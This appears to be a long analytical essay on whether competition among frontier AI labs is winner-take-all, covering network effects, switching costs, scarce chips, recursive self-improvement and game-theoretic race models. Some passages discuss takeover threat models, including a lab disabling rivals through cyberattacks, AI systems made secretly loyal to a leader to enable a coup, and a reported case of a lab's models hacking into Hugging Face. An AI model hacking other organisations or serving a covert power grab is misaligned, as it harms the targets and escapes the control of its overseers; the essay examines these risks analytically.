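A product has network effects if it becomes more useful as more people use it. A simple model shows how strong they must be to tip a market. Let two products, A and B, be equally good. Users' tastes differ, and their preference for A over B is spread evenly between −*t* and +*t*. A product that everyone uses is worth *n* more than one that nobody uses. If A's share is *s*, a user whose preference for A is *x* picks A when *x* + *ns* is greater than *n*(1 − *s*). The share of users who pick A in the next round is therefore

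½ + (*n*/*t*)(*s* − ½).

Each round multiplies A's lead over an even split by *n*/*t*. If A starts with 60% and *n*/*t* is one half, its share falls to 55%, then 52.5%, and continues toward an even split. If *n*/*t* is 2, A's share rises to 70%, then 90%, then 100%. The market tips only when network effects outweigh differences in taste.

For AI models, *n* appears to be small. Claude can answer a question even if nobody else uses Claude, whereas a telephone is useless if nobody else has one. Popular models attract more developers, who build tools around them, but the way businesses use AI has changed so quickly that early leads have not been secure. Okta, a company that manages business log-ins, identifies three successive kinds of AI product since June 2022. GitHub's Copilot, which completes programmers' code, led the first, and ChatGPT began the second a few months later.

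Users' tastes seem to differ widely. Cohen and colleagues estimate that Claude's app earns about $28 a year per daily user, ChatGPT's about $9 and Gemini's about 60 cents. They attribute the gap to strategy, with Claude serving professionals who will pay, ChatGPT serving a mass market, and Google giving Gemini away to protect its search advertising. Labs that serve different people can coexist more easily than labs with identical products, although these differences could fade if all the models become equally good at everything.

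Switching costs are harder to judge, because many companies switch models even though it is a nuisance. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. In the previous year, 47% of their companies had replaced the model inside an application already in use. Of those companies, 70% needed a few weeks or more of extra engineering, and only 13% found the change almost effortless.

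Analysts disagree about whether switching between labs will get harder. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that customers have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so deeply into their systems for testing and releasing software that a better rival model would not replace it. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic has yet to achieve that kind of lock-in. Anthropic's lenient cancellation terms suggest that contracts do little to keep customers from leaving. Ramp Economics Lab has heard from businesses that labs offer discounts for larger commitments.

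Even high switching costs would not necessarily let one lab dominate the market, because they protect whichever lab a customer already uses, including the lab in second or third place. They help a single lab take over only if it already has most of the customers or wins most of the new ones.

The leading lab could extend its lead if conversations with users improved its next model. But ChatGPT had more than 390 million daily users on phones in December 2025, about six times as many as Gemini, and its share was still falling. Volume alone evidently did not let OpenAI pull away. The kind of data might matter more than the amount, and Anthropic may learn a good deal from programmers, so users could still give a lab this advantage within a single field such as coding.

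Economies of scale are the strongest reason to expect few labs. A lab pays for training once and can then spread the cost over any number of customers. This limits how many labs a market can support, but the limit rises as the market grows. If staying at the frontier cost each lab $30 billion a year, a market that yielded $40 billion in annual profit before that cost could support one lab, and one that yielded $100 billion could support three.

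Google threatens OpenAI and Anthropic because it has advertising income to fall back on, makes its own AI chips, and can offer Gemini to people who already use its products. Pejic therefore expects the contest to narrow to Anthropic and Google, with OpenAI short of capital. But he still expects two labs to survive, and he may be underestimating OpenAI, whose revenue is growing about as fast as Anthropic's.

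Buyers have reasons to keep more than one lab in business. In ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency*, Jan Karstens of the software company Avantra says that the authorities ordered Anthropic in the summer to block foreign nationals from its top models. Anthropic could comply in time only by switching the models off for everyone. He says teams that had prepared to lose any one supplier barely noticed, while the rest had to scramble.

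### Could two leaders keep everyone else out?

One argument, made in March 2024, is that the frontier might settle into a stable duopoly, a market dominated by two firms. The two leading labs would each keep some improvements in reserve. If a third company spent, say, $10 billion on a model to match theirs, the leaders would cut their prices or release those improvements. The newcomer would end up third, with too few customers to cover its costs, so any company that foresaw this would stay out.

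The threat works only if the newcomer thinks the leaders are likely enough to carry it out. Suppose its $10 billion model would earn $15 billion if the leaders did nothing and $2 billion if they responded (both earnings figures are invented). It would gain $5 billion in the first case and lose $8 billion in the second, so it should enter only if it puts the chance of a response below 5/13, or about 38%. A leader that has already finished a better model can release it at little cost, so threatening to do that is more believable than threatening a long price war.

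The precedents for this argument are Intel and AMD in processors and Illumina in gene sequencing. Competing with these companies was possible but dangerous, because they had improvements ready to release. If the AI frontier worked the same way, the two leaders could advance slowly and still stay ahead, and they would face less pressure to race until they had solved the safety problems or run out of useful improvements.

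Google has stayed at the frontier, and Axios found that the lead changes hands every few months, which suggests the leader has no large reserve to draw on. Open models follow a few months behind. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, and that open models' share of text traffic on Vercel rose from 13% in April to more than half in August.

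The leaders responded as the argument predicts. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September. But the newcomers did not give up, probably because many of them do not have to recover their costs in the way the argument assumes. xAI, which Ramp lists as SpaceXAI, has SpaceX's backing. xAI's share of businesses on Ramp rose from about 4% to 6.3% in October, and Kharazian now expects a three-way race that will push prices down further. Anthropic is helping to pay for this competitor by renting computing capacity from SpaceX.

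Not every entrant succeeds. Mistral, the leading French lab, has less than 1% of businesses on Ramp as customers. In October, about 70% of AI spending on Ramp went to the two leaders' most advanced models, and the two companies take 89% of the revenue of all AI start-ups (a group that excludes Google), according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. The market is concentrated, but it lacks a barrier to entry that would protect its leaders from new competitors.

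### Prizes that cannot grow quickly

Customers and revenue can multiply within a year. Some of the things that labs need in order to train stronger models cannot.

Advanced chips are the clearest case of labs competing for a limited supply. Anthropic depends on chips from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, and on cloud companies that also sell their own models. It warns investors that the cloud companies could favour their own products when they allocate computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. New chip factories and power stations take years to build, so for a year or two, most of the extra capacity one lab gets is capacity that other labs could have had.

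Even so, two labs can both gain by trading capacity, as Anthropic and SpaceX presumably expected to when they made their deal. Labs outside the deal, such as OpenAI, lose because they now have less capacity to bid for.

Senior researchers are scarce in a similar way, because each can work for only one lab at a time and a new one takes years to train. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, moved to Anthropic in 2024, which strengthened Anthropic's safety research and weakened OpenAI's. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Amodei asks new hires to explain their decision to the rival companies they turned down. But researchers take ideas with them when they move, so the field loses less than the lab they leave.

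Frontier labs compete for investors' money, but one lab's success may also help another raise it. According to Freedom Bunker, an investor in both companies told the Financial Times that "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". Pejic argues, however, that a wild, sustained rally in Anthropic's shares would have encouraged investors to back OpenAI as well, and that the more modest result gave them a cautious benchmark for judging every other AI company.

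### The contest for the Pentagon

Government contracts can also be scarce because the government chooses whom to deal with. In late February 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply AI to the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, said he was declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because it had failed to reach a similar deal. That label can shut a company out of defence work. The dispute was about limits on how the military could use Anthropic's models, including for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Goldman (2026), in *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*.

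Amodei told his staff in a leaked memo that OpenAI's account of the deal was "mendacious" and "safety theater". Altman had recently accused Anthropic of "doublespeak". These are rivals' descriptions of each other and are weak evidence of what either contract would have allowed.

The Pentagon did not have to choose between OpenAI and Anthropic when it awarded the contract. It could have bought from both labs, as many businesses do. US forces were using Claude at the time to help pick out and rank targets in Iran, inside a targeting system built by the software company Palantir, according to a Washington Post report cited by Goldman. The contest became win-or-lose because the Pentagon punished Anthropic for the conditions Anthropic had set.

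That kind of contest pushes a lab to loosen its principles more than to move faster. If one lab refuses a use and another accepts it, the first may lose the work without preventing the use. Because both labs know this, each has a reason to ask for fewer limits than it would if its rival held firm. OpenAI had already dropped its explicit bans on military and warfare uses in 2024.

Anthropic kept growing after it lost the Pentagon's favour. Around the time of the dispute, its revenue run rate was about $19 billion, behind OpenAI's $25 billion, but within two quarters it was well ahead. The breach with the government was also not total. On 29 September, Amodei spoke to reporters at the White House after a meeting on AI with President Trump. We can't tell from this episode how a lab would fare if a government used its full powers against it.

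Elections can also shift political influence from one lab to another. Kharazian notes that after the Democrats swept the November elections, investors marked down SpaceX's AI business because of Musk's ties to the Trump administration. He has found no evidence, though, that businesses will stop buying its products. Labs can want the same things from government, such as more power stations. Competition for influence is closest to zero-sum when labs want opposite rules, or when one asks the state to act against another.

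### Where one lab's gain is another's loss

| Prize | Does one lab's gain leave less for the others? |
|---|---|
| Business customers | Usually not, since at least half of those paying for AI pay both leading labs |
| Revenue | Only in part while total spending grows; almost entirely if it stops |
| Investors' money | Often in any one month, much less over several years |
| Chips and power | Largely, for a year or two, although labs can trade capacity |
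| Senior researchers | Yes, though their ideas spread |
| Government contracts | Only if the government will not deal with several labs |
| Political influence | Yes, when labs want opposite rules |

A frontier lab can currently prosper without its rivals failing. The AI market is still mostly positive-sum, although its recent slowdown in the United States is a reason for caution. Competition for chips, researchers and the state's favour is much closer to zero-sum, and it most directly affects who builds the strongest models. A lab that earns more from its customers can bid more for scarce chips and researchers, so commercial success for several labs at once could intensify the race between them.

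## When would the first lab to get far ahead take everything?

Chips and researchers tend to go to whichever lab can pay most for them. But a lab that had most of both would still have rivals and have to obey the law. To take everything, it would need a decisive strategic advantage, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) for an advantage large enough to achieve complete domination of the world. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that the size of the lead required depends on the opposition. Technology that could have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

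### From Bostrom's book to current work

The idea predates its name, and Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, traces it to the statistician I. J. Good. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine cleverer than people would also be better than people at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and the cycle could leave people far behind. Bostrom asked whether one project could go through this before any other and end up in charge.

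In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical analogies to argue that one project could gain such an advantage even if AI improved without a sudden jump. He was replying to critics who thought it unrealistic that a single project would get far ahead. But one of his historical cases, the Industrial Revolution, is a counterexample. A few nations became far more powerful than the rest, but, as Kokotajlo acknowledges, there were always at least a few of them, and they kept each other in check.

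Researchers have more recently studied how a lead might turn into power. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) considers a milder outcome than world domination, in which one economy pulls so far ahead that its rival can no longer compete. Forethought, a research non-profit, studies how fast AI might improve once it does its own research, and how a small group might use AI to seize power, including by taking over a state from inside.

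For a lead in AI to leave one lab with all the power, four things have to be true together:

1. The lead grows, or it carries the lab past a threshold that gives it power over the others.
2. Rivals cannot copy or steal what the leader has.
3. The leader can turn better AI into economic or coercive power.
4. No government steps in.

A rival would survive if any one of these four conditions failed. If each had an even chance of holding, given that the ones before it did, the chance of all four holding would be one in sixteen, though nobody knows the real chances.

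### Two labs three months apart

Suppose a single number can measure an AI system's capability, and Lab B always reaches Lab A's level three months later. The size of A's lead in capability then depends on how capability grows.

**How many times as capable as B is A? (invented growth curves, *t* in months)**

| Capability | Month 12 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by the same amount each month (*t*) | 1.33 | 1.15 |
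| Doubles every four months | 1.68 | 1.68 |
| Accelerates, as 1/(24 − *t*) | 1.25 | 4 |

In the first row, A's lead matters less and less. In the second, A stays 2 to the power of ¾, or about 1.7, times as capable as B. In the third, B's capability is 1/(27 − *t*), so A is (27 − *t*)/(24 − *t*) times as capable. That is 1.25 times at month 12 and 4 times at month 23. The ratio grows because the labs stay three months apart while progress gets much faster.

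The third curve reaches infinity at month 24, which no real system can do. If progress instead hit a ceiling at month 23, B would reach the same ceiling at month 26, and A's lead would disappear. So even with a large lead, A would take everything only if it used that lead to stop B before B caught up.

A could also win without a growing lead if some level of capability let a lab disable its rivals' computers. A would reach that level three months before B on any of the three curves. The first lab can therefore take everything only if growth accelerates or some level of capability gives a lab power over its rivals, and in both cases the leader must be able to act before its rivals reach the same level.

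### Is AI research speeding itself up?

Recursive self-improvement is the usual reason to expect the third curve. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, found that people use the phrase in conflicting ways (METR, 2026). Some apply it to any feedback from AI models to AI development. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for development that needs no people.

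In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) therefore ask more precisely whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no increase in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. Full automation of research would not guarantee that, because the difficulty of finding new ideas might increase faster than the AI researchers' abilities.

The paper studies a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find better algorithms. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. In past data, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency added about 4.5 points. Algorithmic efficiency has risen roughly in step with research effort, so the loop can sustain an acceleration only if those 4.5 points are enough to double research effort in turn. That requires each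 point to raise research effort by about 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual productivity gain at about 9% per point, compounded. They base this on two figures: Claude's score rose by 16 points from February 2025 to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that using Claude made them about four times as productive. At 15% per point, they would have been roughly ten times as productive.

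Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overstated their gain, so the true average may be lower. But an average can hide a recent rise in the gain. If the last four points alone had doubled productivity (an invented figure), the current gain would be about 19% per point, which is already above the threshold. The paper finds ample evidence that the gain has been growing, and METR says it cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

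An acceleration could also stall. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half of the computing power, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process no longer needed any computing power, training would be only twice as efficient. Experiments could also hold research back, because they need chips, which a lab cannot copy the way it copies software. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, are more optimistic and argue that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. One reason is the number of researchers that AI could add. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive today's biggest innovations, whereas a lab could run thousands or millions of AI researchers.

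AI is quickly taking over research work at the labs, according to their own figures. Anthropic grades its work on Epoch AI's six-level scale, which runs from no AI involvement to no human involvement. At the second-highest level, AI does most of a task and a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* gives the starting point as 1% in March. No work had reached the top level. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on AI rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduced. He guesses that a jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

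Neither figure measures how fast AI itself is improving. Anthropic assembled its index from Slack messages and other internal records, and the tasks that Claude leads could be the easier ones, while the hardest still limit the pace of progress. OpenAI's chart shows how much researchers spend on AI, not what they get for it. The critic Gary Marcus made a similar objection to an Anthropic essay on AI that builds itself, writing in *No need to panic about Anthropic's new blog* that the company had shown only faster coding under human control. Faster coding can still matter, though. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticises Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

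Outside tests show fewer signs of acceleration. Contributors to a public project have made training a small language model 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR had six AI models continue the work from a late stage, with a budget of up to $10,000. According to The Decoder, AI agents had made only small contributions so far. However, the project had already used up many of the easy improvements, and AI may find more to improve in a lab's private code. Earlier in 2026, Todd concluded in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

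Forecasts differ partly because they are about different events. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance that an AI model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median chance of 20% that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong records gave a median of 8%. Clark could be right even if growth didn't triple, if AI did the researchers' work but chips still limited the speed of research.

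### Can followers catch up?

So far, the trailing labs have stayed close. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average, and the lead among the closed labs has changed repeatedly. R&D World reported that Meta returned to the frontier in April 2026 with Muse Spark, which scored 52 on a composite index, compared with 53 for the best model Anthropic was selling and 57 for the joint leaders, from Google and OpenAI.

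Besides hiring the leader's researchers, a follower can train its own model on the outputs of a rival's, which is called distillation. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of doing this, and OpenAI hides the full reasoning of some of its models partly to make distillation harder. Stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, would be even quicker. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a stolen copy and enough chips could run the model without having paid to develop it.

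Parker Whitfill, an economist at METR who co-wrote the paper on recursive self-improvement, has argued that self-improvement could help followers, because a lab that sells its best model also gives rivals a tool for building a better one. Suppose a lab uses its seventh model to build an eighth, then releases the eighth. A rival could use that model to help build a ninth and take the lead, without having paid to develop the seventh or eighth.

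The leader could keep its best model for itself and sell a weaker version, a model that is good at only a few things, or products the best model helped make. If research takes a lot of computing power, the leader could also limit how much outsiders use the model. Even if it released the model, rivals would still have to pay for each use and find chips for their own experiments.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview led on 17 of 18 benchmarks, but it did not plan to release the model publicly. Public rankings can therefore understate how far ahead a leader is. Anthropic's advantage does not seem to have lasted, since Mowshowitz thought its models had slipped against their rivals by the third quarter. But that judgment is about the products Anthropic sold, and outsiders cannot see what each lab had not released.

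A lab that kept its newest models private and sold only old ones would probably have less to spend on chips, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models. But under accelerating growth, even a short delay in release might be enough to keep the leader far ahead. If the follower in the table could cut its lag from three months to two by learning from released models, the leader would still be three times ahead at month 23. Whitfill's argument, though strong against a leader that sells its best model at once, is therefore much weaker against one with enough money to wait.

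Catching up is also harder if most progress comes from inside the leading lab. Sceptics of a one-lab takeover point out that AI projects draw on the whole world's research, so one lab would have to out-innovate everyone else combined. Kokotajlo answers that a lab with a superintelligence could do that. Both could be right about different stages. KatjaGrace (2014) noted in *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, that until a system does most of its own improving, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. During that period, other projects would probably improve at a similar rate.

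### Does better AI turn into power?

A lab can have much better AI than its rivals without having much power over them. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which make an economy more productive. AI may improve fastest at tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. A lab could then speed up its own research for some time while its models remained ordinary at negotiation, manufacturing or war. Cunningham and colleagues also say that small gaps in technical skill between AI companies could grow into large gaps in power, but that requires progress to spread beyond narrow tasks.

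Sytsma models how economic power might accumulate between two competing economies with different levels of technology, deployment and hardware. Better AI leads to wider use, the leader learns from that use how to improve its AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In some, imitation and slow investment eroded the leader's advantage. In others, a modest lead compounded into extreme dominance, even without recursive self-improvement.

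A successful imitation doesn't always end a lead. In January 2025 DeepSeek, working under American export controls, appeared to match leading American models at a fraction of the cost. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an essay that accompanies Sytsma's report, points out that rivals' earnings can diverge even as their models' capabilities converge. A follower with an equally good model but a tenth as many chips would be able to serve far fewer customers.

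So far, though, neither part of this feedback has been decisive among the labs. ChatGPT had far more users than any rival and still lost share, and Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue after starting well behind. The model also leaves out much that matters to a lab. It assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. Its competitors are whole economies, whereas labs buy their chips from the same factory and rent data centres from each other.

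Another obstacle is that a lab starts out small relative to the rest of the world. One estimate in the 2014 discussion was that a team with a $1 billion budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that this would still give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. Today's labs are much larger. Anthropic's costs in the third quarter of 2026 came to about $70 billion a year, so it could match that 10,000-fold team by becoming about 140 times as productive.

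A lab might not need a large share of the world economy if it controlled the right part. Another participant gave the example of the armies of every country in the northern hemisphere, which make up only a small fraction of the economy. Christiano thought the most realistic route was a sudden change in what resources are worth. If AI research quickly became the world's most valuable activity, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources could end up with 90%. He thought this was fairly unlikely, and even less likely if people saw the change coming.

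The ability to disable rivals through cyberattacks is the most concrete candidate for a threshold beyond which the leading lab could take everything. In the summer, OpenAI discovered that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The attack showed that AI agents can break into another company's systems, but a lab that wanted to eliminate its rivals would have to disable several well-defended companies, keep them disabled, and avoid being caught by the police or the army.

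### Could a lab hold power against its own state?

A lab's data centres, staff and bank accounts are all within some state's jurisdiction. Christiano thought a state was significantly more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets by force than the firm was to steal the world's resources without serious repercussions. Similarly, KatjaGrace argued that the atomic bomb might have allowed the United States to dominate the world in 1945, but that the small group that built it would have found it hard to do so alone.

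Anthropic switched off its top models in the summer to obey the American government's order about foreign nationals, which shows that the government can compel a leading lab. A lab with far stronger AI might be less willing to obey, but it would still need electricity, which the government could cut off because AI cannot yet defend a power station.

A foreign government that feared a rival's monopoly on advanced AI might also sabotage the data centres before the project finished. That threat could deter a lab, or the government behind it, from trying to take everything, but only if the foreign government could see what was happening and act in time.

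The main argument on the other side is that a leader could pull ahead before governments can respond. Laws, courts and regulators take months or years to respond, and in the accelerating example most of the leader's relative gain comes in the last few months. Sytsma finds that a follower can achieve much more by acting while the gap is small, and that once an intelligence explosion is under way, the follower can rarely stop the advantage it creates. A government might also choose not to act. When Amodei called for regulation in September, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

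Governments also come to depend on the labs. American forces were relying on Claude even as the Pentagon punished Anthropic, so cutting off a lab completely could weaken the state's defences. That gives a lab some bargaining power, but far less than it would need to rule.

A lab might not have to defeat the state. In the 2014 discussion, one reader cited the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs and Incas as proof that a few hundred people with better technology could overthrow an empire. Others objected that the Spanish had local allies and brought diseases their opponents had no immunity to. Kokotajlo later replied that an AI could find allies too, by advising one side in a human conflict. Forethought's researchers describe a similar danger, in which the head of a lab or a government makes AI systems secretly loyal to himself, and those systems might later run parts of the army or the civil service.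 Fewer people would then be able to hinder a coup by refusing orders.

The weakest part of the winner-take-all argument seems to be the idea that a lab could take power alone against an alert government. A lab allied with part of the government is more plausible, and so is a government that takes over the leading lab and keeps the advantage for itself. But in both cases the lab would have to share the advantage or give it up. The more its leaders expect that, the less they will expect to gain from being first.

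## When is going faster in a lab's own interest, even if it is dangerous?

Labs may be racing hard for an advantage they could never keep. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) distinguishes what players are doing from what would benefit them. For example, people could play aggressive chess at an event where every prize is for checkers, and their strategy would be a mistake. Grace also compares the race to several cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers, and a city can't find out by watching its neighbours pull.

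People use the race to justify going fast despite great harm to others, and to justify not trying to persuade rivals to stop. Both excuses depend on speed being in the lab's own interest. *Against Racing to AGI*, an essay about states, argues that racing is in nobody's interest because cooperation and deterrence would bring most of the benefits with much less risk. That may be true for everyone collectively, but a single lab has to consider what it gains by going faster given what its rivals do. Several researchers have modeled that choice.

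### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and *µ*. Each also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

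A team gets 1 if it wins with an AI that works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival wins with a working AI, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *µ* describes the technology. When it is large, skill mostly decides the winner, and when it is small, a team can win by skipping precautions.

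Suppose two teams know neither their own capability nor each other's, and both choose the same safety level, *s*. Team A considers lowering its safety level by a tiny amount, *ε*.

- **Gain.** A's chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win replaces an outcome worth *s*(1 − *e*) to A with one worth *s*, a difference of *se*. The gain is therefore *εse*/*µ*.
- **Cost.** A would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to work, by *ε*. The cost is *ε*/2.

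The two balance when *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 1.5 and *e* = 1, both teams choose 0.75, so there is a 25% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.375, compared with 0.5 if both had chosen complete safety. Cutting safety is in each team's own interest, but both are worse off when both do it, as in the prisoner's dilemma. Safety does not fall to zero, because winning is worth less when the winner's AI will probably fail.

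More enmity increases the gain from winning, so safety falls. Adding teams also lowers safety. With *n* teams, cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by as much as before, but the team has less to lose by being careless because it would otherwise win only one time in *n*. The equilibrium safety level becomes *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

Information is the surprising part. The percentages below follow from the paper's formulas when *µ* = 1.5.

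**Chance of disaster, by what the teams know**

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks because it can't win otherwise. When teams know each other's capabilities, the gap Δ between the top two matters most. Let *s* now be the leader's safety level. The second team can win by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ, and it gains by doing so if *s* − Δ is more than the *s*(1 − *e*) it would get by losing. The leader can therefore be no safer than Δ/*e* without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. Two evenly matched teams that can see each other's capabilities end up taking almost no precautions, which is a reason to worry about labs that swap the lead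 every few months.

One exception is the bottom row, where enmity is lower and full information is slightly safer than private knowledge. Another is that if skill matters far more than risk-taking, adding teams that know only their own capabilities makes the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and they seldom win in a large field. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder for teams to build the trust needed for an agreement, an effect their model leaves out.

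### When a shared catastrophe drops out

In that model, teams are careful partly because a disaster would cost them the prize. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) describes a race in which the size of the catastrophe has no effect on a player's decision to deploy. Tan mainly has the United States and China in mind, but the logic would apply to any two racers in the same position.

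Two players are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do every kind of mental work that people can. The first to deploy it takes everything. Let *W* be what AGI is worth, *q* the chance that it causes a catastrophe, *D* what a catastrophe costs each player, and *I* what the leader spends on deployment. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD* − *I*
- Follower: −*qD*

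The term *qD* is in both lines because the catastrophe harms both players, whoever caused it. Subtracting the second line from the first removes *qD* and leaves (1 − *q*)*W* − *I*. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI is worth 20, deploying it costs 4, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which each player loses 100. The leader has an 80% chance of gaining the 20, so its expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 4, or −8. The follower's is −20. Deploying is therefore better than following by 12, even though it loses money on average. If each player lost 200 in a catastrophe, the payoffs would be −28 and −40, and the difference would still be 12.

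Tan's "suicide region" is the range of values of *W* at which a player prefers leading to following but expects to lose by leading. In the example, it runs from 5 to 30. Doubling the harm from a catastrophe raises the upper end to 55, because a player then needs a higher *W* to break even by leading but still prefers leading to following once *W* exceeds 5. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that doesn't attack can expect to survive as long as its enemy doesn't attack either. There, the harm from war counts only against attacking, so the prospect of a more destructive war is a better deterrent.

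His subtraction compares being first with being second. It leaves out the outcome in which nobody deploys, which would give each player 0 in this example, much better than −8. The danger cancels out only if the rival is about to deploy whatever the player does and the player's own choice does not change the risk.

The forum essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models two sides that each choose whether to build a superintelligence or pause. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. If the rival builds, catastrophe has the same probability *q* whether or not the other side joins in, so building is better because it adds a chance of winning. If the rival pauses, building alone has an expected payoff of (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, where *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from catastrophe, while pausing has a payoff of zero. Building is then better only if *q* is below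 *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that limit is 10%. The sides are in a prisoner's dilemma below the limit and an assurance game above it. The limit doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

### When a lab's own speed adds risk

If hurrying makes catastrophe more likely, the danger again affects whether a lab should hold back, even against a determined rival. Tan himself assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer people work on safety before deploying it. A rival may be rushing partly because it has a competitor close behind. Suppose that when the lab in the example holds back, its rival takes longer and deploys with a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 20%. The lab's average loss is now 5 if it follows and still 8 if it leads,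 so it should hold back.

In this example, holding back is in the lab's interest if it cuts the risk by more than 12 percentage points. If the catastrophe means a loss of 200, a cut of 6 points is enough. A worse catastrophe now gives the lab more reason to hold back, as one would expect.

The risk can also depend on how many sides are building. The essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In the discussion below it, the author adds that if a losing side's AI could also cause one, and the danger was high enough, pausing could be the best choice whatever the rival did.

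The same reasoning can instead favour going faster, if a lab thinks its rival is more dangerous than itself. If the rival's AI has a 30% risk of catastrophe and the lab's own has a 20% risk, following means an average loss of 30. Leading is then better by 22 instead of 12, and by 32 if the loss from a catastrophe is 200. The lab that worries most about catastrophe then has the strongest reason to hurry. Tan calls the extra incentive the saviour premium. He attributes this kind of reasoning to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though at most one of them can be right that his lab is the safest.

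Tan suggests a deposit that a lab would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the deposit would have to be twice each lab's loss from a catastrophe for the decision to serve both labs' interests. Tan concedes that nobody could post such a sum against global ruin, but because only the deploying lab would pay, even a smaller deposit would make it wait longer. His other remedy is for the labs to share the prize.

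### What a month of delay costs a lab

Whether a lab should slow down therefore depends on how much its own delay improves safety. The economist Li Gan quantifies this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). In Gan's model, each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. The race begins when AI can do all the engineering work of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Better AI speeds up research along the way. At full speed, this takeoff period lasts 18 months, and labs cover the second half of the capability scale in roughly the last three months.

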